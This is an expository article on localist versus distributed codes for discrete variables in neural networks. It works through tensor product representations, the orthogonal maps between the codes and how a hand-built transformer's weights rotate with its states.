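# Localist and distributed codes for discrete variables in neural networks, and the orthogonal maps between them

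## Variables, values and neurons: the background

Localist and distributed codes are two ways an artificial neural network can represent a discrete piece of information in the activities of its neurons. A localist code gives each item its own neuron. A distributed code gives each item a pattern of activity over many neurons, which are also used in the patterns for other items. The distinction took shape in neural network research in the 1980s. It still matters for finding out what a trained network computes, because it affects whether to examine single neurons or patterns across many.

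The items here are values of variables. A variable is a discrete property that the network tracks, and its values are the finitely many settings it can take. In *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) hand-programmed a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that reads one question with its answer and then answers a new question on the same template. For every symbol in the prompt, the network tracks variables such as "region", whose values include the example's question, the example's answer and the new question.

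Suppose a network with four neurons records the values of two variables, x and y, each of which can be 1 or 2. In this example, x = 2 and y = 1. In a fully local embedding, every neuron stands for one value of one variable. Neurons 1 and 2 stand for x = 1 and x = 2, and neurons 3 and 4 stand for y = 1 and y = 2, so the network switches on neurons 2 and 3. In a semi-local embedding, neurons 1 and 2 still belong to x and neurons 3 and 4 to y, but each value is a pattern over both of its variable's neurons. A block of neurons reserved for one variable is called a register. A fully distributed embedding has no registers, and all four neurons carry both x and y.

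| Code for "x = 2, y = 1" | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully local | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Semi-local | −0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Fully distributed | 0.28 | 0.96 | −0.96 | 0.28 |

The last row looks like noise, yet x and y are just as recoverable from it as from the top row.

### Vectors, axes and rotations

Each row of the table is a hidden state, the vector (ordered list) of the activities of all neurons at one layer of the network and one position in the text. A neuron is one slot in that list and holds one number. A hidden state of four neurons is a point in a space with four coordinate axes, one per neuron. These axes make up the neuron basis. With two neurons, the axes point along (1, 0) and (0, 1). Vectors like these, with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, are called one-hot vectors.

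The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, (1, 2) · (3, 4) = 3 + 8 = 11. A dot product of zero means that the vectors are at right angles, and the dot product of a vector with itself is its squared length. A set of vectors is orthonormal if each has length 1 and every pair is at right angles. The one-hot vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are orthonormal. The vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) are also orthonormal, with a dot product of −0.48 + 0.48 = 0, but they are dense, meaning that they have no zero entries. The vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) are not orthonormal, because their dot product is 0.8. Orthonormality makes a code easy to read. The semi-local code above uses (0.8, 0.6) for value 1 and (−0.6, 0.8) for value 2. If the x register contains (−0.6, 0.8), its dot product with the vector for value 1 is 0 and its dot product with the vector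 for value 2 is 1, so x has value 2.

An orthogonal matrix is a square table of numbers whose columns form an orthonormal set. Multiplying by it rotates or reflects the whole space and leaves every length and every dot product as it was. For example,

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns the plane by about 37 degrees. It sends (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1) to (−0.6, 0.8), which is to say that it carries the one-hot patterns for values 1 and 2 onto the dense patterns for the same values.

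A transformer's hidden state at a given position is a running sum, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. If the register for x holds (1, 0) and a layer adds (−1, 1), the register then holds (0, 1), and x has changed from value 1 to value 2.

### What "local" and "distributed" meant in 1986

In *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge* (1986), Feldman asked how brains store concepts and began by defining two extremes. At the "punctate" extreme, each concept has its own neuron (the "grandmother cell"). At the "holographic" extreme, each concept is a pattern over all the units. Feldman thought neither could be right. The usual objection to the punctate view was that concepts would be lost as neurons die each day, but he thought three or five copies of each unit would solve this. He was more concerned about the number of neurons required. A brain would need a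 separate neuron for one's grandmother at every age, in every outfit and in every posture, whereas a hundred on-off units can form 2¹⁰⁰ different patterns. He preferred compact codes near the punctate extreme. He also complained that "distributed representation" was no longer a useful term because people used it for everything from a full hologram to a scheme in which two units share a concept.

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart argued for distributed codes in *Distributed Representations* (1986). In their definition, each entity is represented by a pattern of activity over many computing elements, and each element takes part in representing many entities. They used separate modules for different kinds of thing, with distributed patterns inside each module, and described such codes as "local at a global scale but global at a local scale". Their example is the fact that chimpanzees like onions.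 If "chimpanzee" and "onion" were alternative patterns over the same units, the network could hardly hold both at once. So they gave the network one module for the agent of the liking and another for its patient (the thing liked), and let either module hold the pattern for any item. They wrote that "what is localized is the role", which describes the semi-local code if "role" is replaced with "variable".

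Hinton and colleagues, the best-known advocates of distributed codes, valued them above all for generalization. When a network learns something new about chimpanzees, its response to gorillas also changes if the two patterns overlap. They noted that orthogonal patterns would prevent all interference between stored items but would also prevent this generalization. The patterns (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) are distributed by any definition in use, but they overlap no more than (1, 0) and (0, 1) do. A dense orthonormal code therefore lacks the overlap that this generalization requires.

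### Two senses of "distributed"

A code can meet one part of the 1986 definition without the other: it can use many neurons for each value without using each neuron for many variables. The semi-local code is an example, because both neurons of the x register help represent every value of x and neither helps represent y.

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, uses NETtalk, a 1980s network that learned to pronounce written English, to distinguish how a network represents variables from how it represents their values. NETtalk's input is a window of seven letters. Each position has its own pool of units, with one unit per letter. Smolensky calls this local in two respects, because different letters in one position activate different units and different positions occupy different pools. An early, unpublished version of NETtalk kept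 the seven pools, but the units in each pool stood for features of letter shapes, such as a closed loop or an ascending line, so a pattern of active units represented each letter.

Later writers have not settled on one of the two senses. According to LibreTexts' *Local versus Distributed Representations*, van Gelder argued in 1991 that superposition defines a distributed representation, meaning that the same resources hold many contents at the same time. By that definition, the semi-local code is not distributed across variables. "Superposition" has since gained a narrower meaning in work on small trained networks, which Bau (2024) explains to students in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*. There it means that a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has neurons, which is possible only if the features' vectors are not all orthogonal. The fully distributed row of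 the table is superposed only in van Gelder's sense, because x and y share all four neurons but the vectors remain orthogonal. In a 2023 note, Anthropic divides "distributed representation" differently, into "composition" and "superposition", and argues that the two compete.

### Roles, fillers and the tensor product

If all variables share all neurons, the code must also represent which value belongs to which variable. Adding the patterns for "1" and "2" does not do this, since the sum is the same for "x = 2, y = 1" as for "x = 1, y = 2". Hinton and colleagues had already sketched a solution in which the identity of each part is combined with its role into a single new pattern, and these combined patterns are then added.

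Smolensky, in *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems* (1987), turned the sketch into algebra. Every variable gets a role vector, every value gets a filler vector, and the network represents "this variable has this value" by the outer product of the two, that is, by the grid of all products of an entry of the role vector with an entry of the filler vector. One neuron holds each cell of the grid. To represent several variables at once, the network adds the grids. The result is a tensor product representation, or TPR:

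$$T = \sum_i r_i \otimes f_i$$

where $r_i$ is the role vector of variable $i$ and $f_i$ is the filler vector of its current value.

The table's last row comes from this recipe. Take the role vectors (0.6, 0.8) for x and (0.8, −0.6) for y, and keep the filler vectors (0.8, 0.6) for value 1 and (−0.6, 0.8) for value 2. Then

$$\underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} -0.36 & 0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}}_{x\,=\,2} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 0.64 & 0.48 \\ -0.48 & -0.36 \end{pmatrix}}_{y\,=\,1} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.28 & 0.96 \\ -0.96 & 0.28 \end{pmatrix}$$

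and reading the grid row by row gives the four activities. To get the value of x back, weight the two rows of the grid by the two entries of x's role vector and add: 0.6 × (0.28, 0.96) + 0.8 × (−0.96, 0.28) = (−0.6, 0.8), which is the filler vector for value 2. The contribution of y cancels because the two role vectors stand at right angles. Smolensky showed that exact recovery needs less than this. It is enough that the role vectors are linearly independent (none of them is a weighted sum of the others), although the vectors for reading out the values then differ from the role vectors themselves.

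If the role vectors are the one-hot vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), each outer product fills one row of the grid with a copy of the filler vector and leaves the other row at zero. The rows are registers, and the code is semi-local. If the filler vectors are one-hot as well, each outer product has a single 1, and the code is fully local. This is why Smolensky called the local and semi-local codes "trivial special cases of a general binding procedure". Most models of the time used one of these special cases, but their designers did not mention role vectors because these were implicit in the layout of the pools.

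He wanted the general case for its capacity. A purely local code needs one neuron for every combination of variable and value, and most of these neurons are idle at any moment. Both codes with registers also have a fixed limit, since a network with four registers can hold at most four variables. Dense role vectors avoid this abrupt limit. As the network takes on more variables than its role vectors can keep apart, the readings gradually become less distinct. Orthonormal role vectors also lack this advantage, because a four-dimensional space can hold only four mutually orthogonal vectors.

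The names used here for the three codes come from Smolensky and colleagues. They chose the fully local code for their hand-built transformer because it is easy to read, and they expect transformers that learn from data to have distributed codes instead. By default, the simulator for the hand-built transformer has 41 registers of 96 neurons each, 3,936 in all.

### The observer of single neurons

Feldman reports an argument, already circulating in 1986, that a change of axes could remove the distinction between localist and distributed codes. Any pattern of activity is a vector, and some choice of axes makes that vector one of the axes. Relative to those axes, the pattern is a single active unit. Feldman rejected this argument for three reasons. First, real units have thresholds, so linear algebra cannot describe the system. Second, a single change of axes works for all concepts only if they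 are independent of one another, and therefore few. Third, the two kinds of code differ radically in what a network can compute with them.

Smolensky was more receptive four years later. Under his definitions, purely local, semi-local and fully distributed representations differ only in how their vectors lie relative to the neuron axes. He said that whether this difference matters depends on what the network does with the vectors. The three codes lead to the same behaviour, with a few qualifications, if every unit's activity is a weighted sum of its inputs, but this equivalence fails if the network contains nonlinear units.

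The choice of code matters in practice to someone who studies a network by recording one neuron at a time. In the small example, suppose an observer records neuron 1 as (x, y) takes the values (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 1) and (2, 2). In the fully local code, the neuron reads 1, 1, 0, 0, and the observer concludes that it stands for x = 1. In the semi-local code, it reads 0.8, 0.8, −0.6, −0.6, which still depends only on x. In the fully distributed code, it reads 1.12, 0, 0.28, −0.84, four levels that don't correspond to either variable alone. Yet all three codes hold the same information, and the vectors for any two bindings have the same lengths and the same angle between them in each code. Since the local and distributed networks differ only by a rotation, it is unclear whether the observer of the local network has learned anything about it beyond the direction of its axes.

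## Writing the same values in three codes and rotating one into another

Smolensky and colleagues write that their semi-local and fully distributed embeddings are "isomorphic, under orthogonal linear transformations, to the fully local embedding", which makes the three codes equivalent. An appendix to their paper gives the tensor product algebra, but they don't write out the transformation in either place. Writing it out takes a few lines of matrix algebra. The explicit formula also shows that most rotations of a local code are not tensor product representations, a point the quoted sentence leaves open.

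### The codes as matrix products

Suppose a network tracks $M$ variables, each with $d$ possible values, using $Md$ neurons arranged in a grid $Z$ with one row per variable and one column per value. If variable $i$ has value $j$, row $i$ has a 1 in column $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Reading the grid row by row gives the hidden state as a list of $Md$ activities. This is the fully local code, and each row is a register.

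Smolensky and colleagues build the same code by concatenation. They give each variable a run of consecutive neurons, one per value, and join the runs end to end. This is the same as adding one vector per variable, each with zeros outside that variable's run. The other two codes are also sums of one vector per variable, and differ only in which vectors are added.

The semi-local code uses an orthogonal $d \times d$ matrix $F$ whose rows are the filler vectors $f_1, \dots, f_d$. Multiplying a one-hot row with its 1 in column $j$ by $F$ gives $f_j$. The grid $ZF$ therefore still has one row per variable, but each row now holds the dense pattern for that variable's value.

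For the fully distributed code, choose an orthogonal $M \times M$ matrix $R$ as well, with the role vectors $r_1, \dots, r_M$ as its rows. The code is

$$T = R^\top Z F = \sum_{i=1}^{M} r_i^\top f_{v(i)}$$

where $v(i)$ is the current value of variable $i$ and the sign $\top$ stands for the transpose, which exchanges rows and columns. Each term of the sum is a column times a row, in other words the outer product of a role vector and a filler vector, so $T$ is the tensor product representation from the previous section in matrix form.

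The two codes with registers are special cases of the third, because $R$ is the identity matrix $I$ in both, and in the fully local code $F$ is too. The remaining combination, in which $R$ is dense and $F$ is the identity, has no name. In this case each value (not each variable) has its own block of neurons, which contains the sum of the role vectors of all variables that currently have that value. Smolensky's 1990 definitions also do not include this case, although it is a rotation of the local code like the others.

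### The map between them

$R^\top Z F$ acts on a grid, but a hidden state is a list, so we still need a matrix that has the same effect on the list. We can build it using the Kronecker product $A \otimes B$ of two matrices, which replaces each entry $A_{ai}$ of $A$ with the block $A_{ai}B$.

Consider any product $AXB$ in which $X$ is a grid of neurons. Its entry in row $a$ and column $b$ is

$$(AXB)_{ab} = \sum_{i,j} A_{ai}\, X_{ij}\, B_{jb}.$$

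The old neuron $(i,j)$ thus contributes to the new neuron $(a,b)$ with the weight $A_{ai}B_{jb}$, and this is the entry of $A \otimes B^\top$ in the row for $(a,b)$ and the column for $(i,j)$. Put $A = R^\top$ and $B = F$, and write $z$ and $t$ for the grids $Z$ and $T$ read out row by row. Then

$$t = Qz, \qquad Q = R^\top \otimes F^\top.$$

To prove that $Q$ is orthogonal, it is enough to show that $Q^\top Q = I$. Two standard rules do the work: the transpose of $A \otimes B$ is $A^\top \otimes B^\top$, and $(A \otimes B)(C \otimes D) = AC \otimes BD$. Hence

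$$Q^\top Q = (R \otimes F)(R^\top \otimes F^\top) = RR^\top \otimes FF^\top = I \otimes I = I.$$

The last steps use only the orthogonality of $R$ and $F$. The inverse of $Q$ is its transpose, $R \otimes F$, so $z = (R \otimes F)\,t$ converts the distributed code back to the local one. In grid form, this is $Z = R\,T\,F^\top$.

The map from the fully local code to the fully distributed code is a product of two rotations. The first, $I \otimes F^\top$, takes the fully local code to the semi-local code by applying the same small rotation inside every register. The second, $R^\top \otimes I$, takes the semi-local code to the fully distributed code by mixing the registers in the same way at every position. The two rotations can be applied in either order.

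In 1990, Smolensky made the weaker claim that "linear transformations" map the three kinds of code into one another. His definitions did not require orthonormal vectors. If the role vectors are merely linearly independent, and the filler vectors are too, then $R$, $F$ and $R^\top \otimes F^\top$ still have inverses, but the map stretches some directions more than others and changes the angles between states. The 2024 embeddings require orthonormal vectors, which makes the map a rotation or reflection.

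### Two variables with two values each

Take $M = d = 2$, with variables x and y, and

$$R = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad F = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The role vectors are about (0.71, 0.71) for x and (0.71, −0.71) for y. The filler vectors are (0.6, 0.8) for value 1 and (−0.8, 0.6) for value 2. (These are not the numbers used in the previous section, whose role vectors do not give such tidy results.)

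For x = 1 and y = 2, the local grid has its 1s on the diagonal, so $Z = I$ and $ZF = F$. The first row of $R^\top F$ is the sum of the two rows of $F$ divided by $\sqrt2$, and the second row is their difference divided by $\sqrt2$:

$$T = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} -0.2 & 1.4 \\ 1.4 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} -0.14 & 0.99 \\ 0.99 & 0.14 \end{pmatrix}$$

The same calculation for the other three states completes the list.

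| (x, y) | Fully local | Semi-local | Fully distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | (0.6, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8) | (0.85, 1.13, 0, 0) |
| (1, 2) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | (0.6, 0.8, −0.8, 0.6) | (−0.14, 0.99, 0.99, 0.14) |
| (2, 1) | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (−0.8, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8) | (−0.14, 0.99, −0.99, −0.14) |
| (2, 2) | (0, 1, 0, 1) | (−0.8, 0.6, −0.8, 0.6) | (−1.13, 0.85, 0, 0) |

One matrix carries every entry of the second column to its neighbour in the fourth:

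$$Q = R^\top \otimes F^\top \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.42 & -0.57 & 0.42 & -0.57 \\ 0.57 & 0.42 & 0.57 & 0.42 \\ 0.42 & -0.57 & -0.42 & 0.57 \\ 0.57 & 0.42 & -0.57 & -0.42 \end{pmatrix}$$

Applied to (1, 0, 0, 1), it adds its first and fourth columns, which gives (−0.14, 0.99, 0.99, 0.14) up to rounding.

A fully distributed code is supposed to be dense, but the last column of the table contains zeros. With this particular $R$, neurons 1 and 2 carry the sum of the two filler vectors and neurons 3 and 4 carry their difference, which is zero whenever x and y have the same value. Someone recording neurons 3 and 4 might mistake them for a register that signals disagreement between x and y, but these zeros depend on the choice of role vectors. With the role vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), the second row of the grid is 0.8 times one filler vector minus 0.6 times the other, which is not zero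 when the two are equal.

### Dot products count agreements

In the local code, two states have a 1 in the same place only where a variable has the same value in both. Their dot product is therefore the number of variables on which they agree: (1, 0, 1, 0) · (1, 0, 0, 1) = 1, because (1, 1) and (1, 2) agree on x and differ on y. An orthogonal map leaves dot products alone, so the count must come out the same in the other codes. For the same two states in the distributed code,

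$$0.85 \times (-0.14) + 1.13 \times 0.99 + 0 + 0 \approx -0.12 + 1.12 = 1,$$

and for (1, 2) and (2, 1), which agree on nothing, the four products are 0.02, 0.98, −0.98 and −0.02, with a sum of zero. Going through all the pairs gives one table that holds for all three codes.

| | (1, 1) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
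| (2, 2) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

This is the Gram matrix of the four states, and it determines the distances between them. The squared distance between two states is twice the number of variables on which they differ, so states that differ on one variable are $\sqrt2$ apart and states that differ on both are 2 apart. The four states are therefore the corners of a square with side $\sqrt2$. Changing the code changes only the square's position relative to the neuron axes.

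Smolensky and colleagues derive the count without going through the local code. The dot product of two outer products factors into the dot product of the roles times the dot product of the fillers. With orthonormal role vectors, every cross term between different variables drops out, which leaves

$$T \cdot T' = \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_{v(i)} \cdot f_{v'(i)}.$$

If the filler vectors are orthonormal too, each term is 1 or 0. Smolensky and colleagues require only that the filler vectors have length 1. Each term is then the cosine of the angle between two filler vectors, which is 1 only if they are identical. A total of $M$ still means agreement on every variable, but partial agreement need not give a whole number. For example, with (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) as filler vectors, the states (1, 1) and (1, 2) have the dot product 1.8. The weaker condition is enough for their hand-built transformer, which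 only has to distinguish a perfect match from an imperfect one.

The hand-built transformer also leaves some variables unset. An unset variable has a row of zeros in $Z$, so it adds nothing to the sum and doesn't count as a match with any value. The squared length of a state is then the number of variables that have a value.

### Reading a value back out

The previous section read x out of a distributed code by weighting the rows of the grid with the role vector of x. For variable $i$, this means multiplying the grid from the left by $r_i$, and orthonormality removes every term but one:

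$$r_i\,T = \sum_{k=1}^{M} (r_i \cdot r_k)\, f_{v(k)} = f_{v(i)}$$

For the state (1, 2), the role vector of x gives 0.71 × (−0.14, 0.99) + 0.71 × (0.99, 0.14) ≈ (0.6, 0.8), which is the filler vector for value 1. The second entry of y's role vector is negative, so the second term is subtracted, which gives (−0.8, 0.6), the filler vector for value 2.

A single dot product can also test whether a variable has a given value, for example whether x equals 1. The detector for x = 1 is the outer product of the role vector of x with the filler vector for value 1, read out row by row as (0.42, 0.57, 0.42, 0.57). Its dot product with the state (1, 2) is 1, and with the state (2, 1) it is 0. The four detectors, one for each value of each variable, are the rows of $R \otimes F$. Applying all four rotates the state back to the local code, where the activity of neuron 1 shows directly whether x equals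 1.

Smolensky pointed out that a tensor product treats role and filler symmetrically, so the procedure also works in reverse, using a filler vector to retrieve the variables bound to it. Multiplying the grid for (1, 2) from the right by the filler vector for value 1 gives (0.71, 0.71), the role vector of x. For the state (1, 1), the same operation gives (1.41, 0), the sum of the role vectors of x and y, because both variables have the value 1. Unlike reading the value of a variable, looking up variables by value may therefore return a sum that still has to be separated into individual role vectors.

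Smolensky also analyzed reading with role vectors that are not orthogonal. The reading for variable $i$ then contains a share of the filler vector of every other variable $j$. He called this share the intrusion of role $j$ into role $i$. For role vectors of length 1, it equals the cosine of the angle between them. With a cosine of 0.3, one other variable adds only 0.3 of its filler vector to the reading. But if x has value 1 and four other variables all have value 2, their shares add up to 1.2, which exceeds the 1 for the correct value, and x reads as 2. Orthonormal role vectors have no intrusion, regardless of the number of variables.

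All of this assumes an intact network. Smolensky noted that the maps between the codes do not preserve locality, "so that local damage to the networks will have different effects". Silencing a neuron deletes one axis, and the rotation changes what lies along that axis. In the local code, silencing neuron 1 leaves the network unable to register x = 1, so the two states with x = 1 lose their value for x, but everything else remains readable. In the distributed code, each variable is read as the value whose filler vector gives the larger dot product. Three of the four states still read correctly on both variables after neuron 1 is silenced. The fourth, (2, 2), shrinks to (0, 0.85, 0, 0). Both of its readings become (0, 0.6), which has a dot product of 0.48 with the filler vector for value 1 and 0.36 with that for value 2, so the state is misread as (1, 1).

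### A test for the existence of a rotation

The Kronecker formula applies to codes whose role and filler vectors are known. A general criterion applies to any two lists of vectors, even when their construction is unknown.

*Let $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and $b_1, \dots, b_n$ be two lists of vectors with $D$ entries each. An orthogonal matrix $Q$ with $Qa_k = b_k$ for every $k$ exists if and only if the two lists have the same Gram matrix, that is, if $a_k \cdot a_l = b_k \cdot b_l$ for every $k$ and $l$.*

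One direction is immediate. If $Q$ exists, then $b_k \cdot b_l = a_k^\top Q^\top Q\, a_l = a_k \cdot a_l$.

For the other direction, suppose that the Gram matrices are equal. Take any weights $c_1, \dots, c_n$. The squared length of a weighted sum depends on the vectors only through their dot products, so

$$\Big\| \sum_k c_k b_k \Big\|^2 = \sum_{k,l} c_k c_l\, (b_k \cdot b_l) = \sum_{k,l} c_k c_l\, (a_k \cdot a_l) = \Big\| \sum_k c_k a_k \Big\|^2.$$

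We define $Q$ on all weighted sums of the first list by sending $\sum_k c_k a_k$ to $\sum_k c_k b_k$. This is well defined because if two sets of weights give the same sum of the $a_k$, their difference gives a vector of length zero. By the equation above, the same difference applied to the $b_k$ also gives a vector of length zero, so the two sets of weights give the same sum of the $b_k$. $Q$ is linear, sends each $a_k$ to $b_k$, and preserves lengths by the same equation. Because it is linear and preserves lengths, it also preserves dot products, by the identity $u \cdot v = \tfrac12(\|u+v\|^2 - \|u\|^2 - \|v\|^2)$.

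We still need to extend $Q$ to the vectors orthogonal to the first list. A length-preserving map sends no nonzero vector to zero, so the two lists span spaces of equal dimension, and their orthogonal complements also have equal dimension. We choose an orthonormal basis for each complement and define $Q$ to map the first basis to the second. The extended map preserves dot products on the full space, so it is orthogonal.

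The criterion lets us compare two tables instead of searching over rotations. For the four states of the example, this means comparing ten numbers (the diagonal and one half of the rest). The filler vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) give a code whose table has 1.8 where the local code's has 1, so no rotation turns that code into the local one. Both tables must list the states in the same order, so that the code for (1, 2) in one network is compared with the code for (1, 2) in the other. The comparison needs only the vectors themselves, so it also applies to hidden states measured in a trained model.

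The proof leaves some freedom in the choice of $Q$, as the example shows. In each of its codes, (1, 1) plus (2, 2) equals (1, 2) plus (2, 1), so the four states span only three of the four dimensions. In the local code, the remaining direction is (1, 1, −1, −1), and $Q$ can either keep its sign or flip it. Two orthogonal maps therefore send every local state to its distributed counterpart: $R^\top \otimes F^\top$, and the same map applied after a reflection, which is not a Kronecker product. In general, states with every variable set leave $M - 1$ dimensions unused. The ambiguity disappears if the list includes the states in which only one variable has a value. These are the $Md$ bindings, which form an orthonormal basis, so they determine $Q$ uniquely.

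### Unequal numbers of values

The grid $Z$ has $d$ columns for every variable. Real variables rarely all have the same number of values, and Smolensky and colleagues define the fully local code so that each variable can have its own number. If x has two values and y has three, the local code needs five neurons, which cannot fill a grid with two equal rows. We can pad the grid by giving x a third column that it never uses. The simulator of the hand-built transformer pads much more than this. It gives a full register of 96 neurons even to the flag that marks whether a position is still part of the parsing stage, which the program only ever sets to 0 or 1.

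Only the tensor product needs the padding. Any orthogonal $5 \times 5$ matrix turns the unpadded local code into another code with the same Gram matrix, and most such matrices give a dense code. A $2 \times 2$ rotation inside the x register and a $3 \times 3$ rotation inside the y register give a semi-local code, also without padding. In the padded construction, however, all variables share the matrix $F$, so value 2 has the same pattern in both registers. Smolensky and colleagues define two variables as having the same value when their patterns are identical. Without padding, the registers have different lengths and cannot hold the same pattern, so a network that compares x with y would need an extra map between them.

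### More neurons, or fewer

A hidden state usually has room for more than one set of variables. Smolensky and colleagues expect their variables to account for only part of a trained network's hidden state, which may also encode many other properties. If the number of neurons $N$ is larger than $Md$, the map from the local code is a tall matrix $V$ with $N$ rows and $Md$ orthonormal columns. Since $V^\top V = I$, the map preserves every dot product and $V^\top$ recovers the local code. The product $VV^\top$ projects the larger space onto the subspace that the code occupies and discards everything else, so it is not the identity. Strictly, then, the larger code is an isometric copy of the local one (a copy with all lengths and angles intact), not a rotation of it. This distinction makes no practical difference as long as the hidden state contains nothing else, because appending zeros to the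 shorter vectors gives both codes the same number of dimensions and the Gram criterion applies again. Once the other dimensions carry other information, that information also contributes to the dot products of complete hidden states, and the dot product gives the count of agreements only within the code's subspace.

Fewer neurons can also suffice. The four states of the example span three dimensions, so three neurons can hold them:

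| (x, y) | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.85 | 1.13 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | −0.14 | 0.99 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | −0.14 | 0.99 | −1 |
| (2, 2) | −1.13 | 0.85 | 0 |

These vectors have the same Gram matrix as before. States with every variable set can be represented with as few as $M(d-1)+1$ neurons. For large registers, this reduces the number of neurons only slightly. For example, 41 variables with 96 values each would need 3,896 neurons instead of 3,936. If variables can be unset, no reduction is possible, because the individual bindings need $Md$ orthogonal directions and therefore at least $Md$ neurons.

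### Rotations that are not tensor products

Every tensor product code with orthonormal roles and fillers is a rotation or reflection of the local code, but the converse is false. An orthogonal matrix of size $n$ has $n(n-1)/2$ free parameters. For $M = 2$ variables with $d = 3$ values each, the hidden state has six neurons, so the orthogonal maps on it have 15 free parameters. Maps of the form $R^\top \otimes F^\top$ have only 4, one for $R$ and three for $F$. The gap grows quickly with size, and for 41 variables with 96 values each, the counts are about 7.7 million and 5,380. An orthogonal map picked at random will therefore practically never have the Kronecker form.

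A map outside this family is easy to construct for the two-variable example. Leave neurons 2 and 3 of the local code alone and rotate neurons 1 and 4 into each other by 45 degrees. The vector for "x = 1" changes from (1, 0, 0, 0) to about (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71), which as a grid is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.71 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.71 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In an outer product of two vectors, all rows are multiples of one another. The two rows of this grid aren't multiples, so no role vector and filler vector have it as their outer product. The code still has the same Gram matrix as the local code, and the inverse rotation recovers every value exactly.

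Swapping neurons 3 and 4 is an even simpler example. The result is still a fully local code, with one neuron for each value of each variable, but the values of y are now in the opposite order. This map is not a Kronecker product either, because it treats the two registers differently. The state (1, 1) becomes (1, 0, 0, 1), and "x = 1" no longer has the same pattern as "y = 1". The tensor product form therefore specifies which value of x corresponds to which value of y, which the Gram matrix of the states does not. In the original example, x and y agree in the states (1, 1) and (2, 2), but relabelling the values of y only reorders the rows and columns of the Gram matrix.

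How much this matters depends on the definition of a tensor product code in a network. If the neurons themselves must form the grid, as in the definition of the fully distributed embedding, then almost every rotation of a local code fails to qualify. The hypotheses that Smolensky and colleagues propose for trained models are more lenient. They require only that the hidden vectors fit a tensor product representation after "an appropriate linear transformation". Any rotated local code meets that condition, since undoing the rotation is a linear transformation and the local code is itself a tensor product. Such a fit would therefore support the presence of separately readable variables with discrete values, but it would not identify a unique grid of role and filler features within the neurons.

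## Checking that the network's computation survives the rotation

An orthogonal map relates the stored patterns of two codes, but a network also has to compute with those patterns. Weights written for the localist code produce meaningless outputs when they receive distributed states. A network that uses the rotated code is therefore equivalent to the original only if its weights are rotated along with the states and every other operation has a counterpart with the same effect in the new code.

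### Linear networks

Smolensky compared two descriptions of the same network in "Neural and Conceptual Interpretation of PDP Models", chapter 22 of *Parallel Distributed Processing* (1986). One lists the activity of every neuron, and the other lists how strongly each of a set of patterns is present. In the simplest case, a linear network, where every new activity is a weighted sum of old ones, both descriptions work equally well.

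The reason takes one line. Let $z$ be the list of neuron activities and let $W$ contain the weights, so that the next state is $Wz$. In the coordinates $t = Qz$, the next state is

$$QWz = (QWQ^\top)\,t.$$

The rule has the same form as before, with the weight matrix $QWQ^\top$ in place of $W$.

Suppose the four-neuron network of the previous section exchanges the values of x and y. In the local code, $W$ swaps neuron 1 with neuron 3 and neuron 2 with neuron 4. In the distributed code, $QWQ^\top$ is a diagonal matrix with entries 1, 1, −1, −1, so neurons 1 and 2 keep their activities and the activities of neurons 3 and 4 change sign. This turns (−0.14, 0.99, 0.99, 0.14), the pattern for (1, 2), into (−0.14, 0.99, −0.99, −0.14), the pattern for (2, 1). The two wiring diagrams look unrelated, because every connection in the local code crosses from one register to the other, while each neuron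 in the distributed code connects only to itself.

Smolensky's argument has two limits. Local damage affects the two codes differently, as the previous section showed. Nonlinear units, such as those with a threshold, cause a deeper problem. Each neuron applies its threshold to its own activity, so the new strength of a pattern depends on each neuron's activity after thresholding, and the rule for patterns no longer has the same form as the rule for neurons.

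In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) expected descriptions in terms of whole patterns to match symbolic models only approximately. The hand-built transformer of 2024 implements a symbolic program exactly, even though it contains nonlinear operations.

Every operation $g$, linear or not, has a rotated counterpart that rotates the state back with $Q^\top$, applies $g$, and rotates the result forward with $Q$. Since this counterpart always exists, the thing to check is whether the network can carry it out with the parts it has.

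### The Discrete-Attention-only Transformer

Smolensky and colleagues call their network a Discrete-Attention-only Transformer, or DAT. Each layer has one attention head, which lets one position in the text retrieve information from another. The network has no feed-forward blocks or normalization layers, unlike ordinary transformers. Each layer implements one condition-action rule, called a production, which copies certain values from a position $n$ to a position $N$ if $n$ meets a condition set by $N$. The program for completing templates has 29 productions.

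At every position, a layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from the hidden state $i$. The layer matches queries against keys, and the value vector holds what the position would pass on. Each vector is a matrix times $i$ plus a constant vector, for example $k = W_k\, i + b_k$. Rotating the network replaces $W_k$ with $QW_kQ^\top$ and $b_k$ with $Qb_k$, and likewise for the query and value, so all three vectors are rotated by $Q$.

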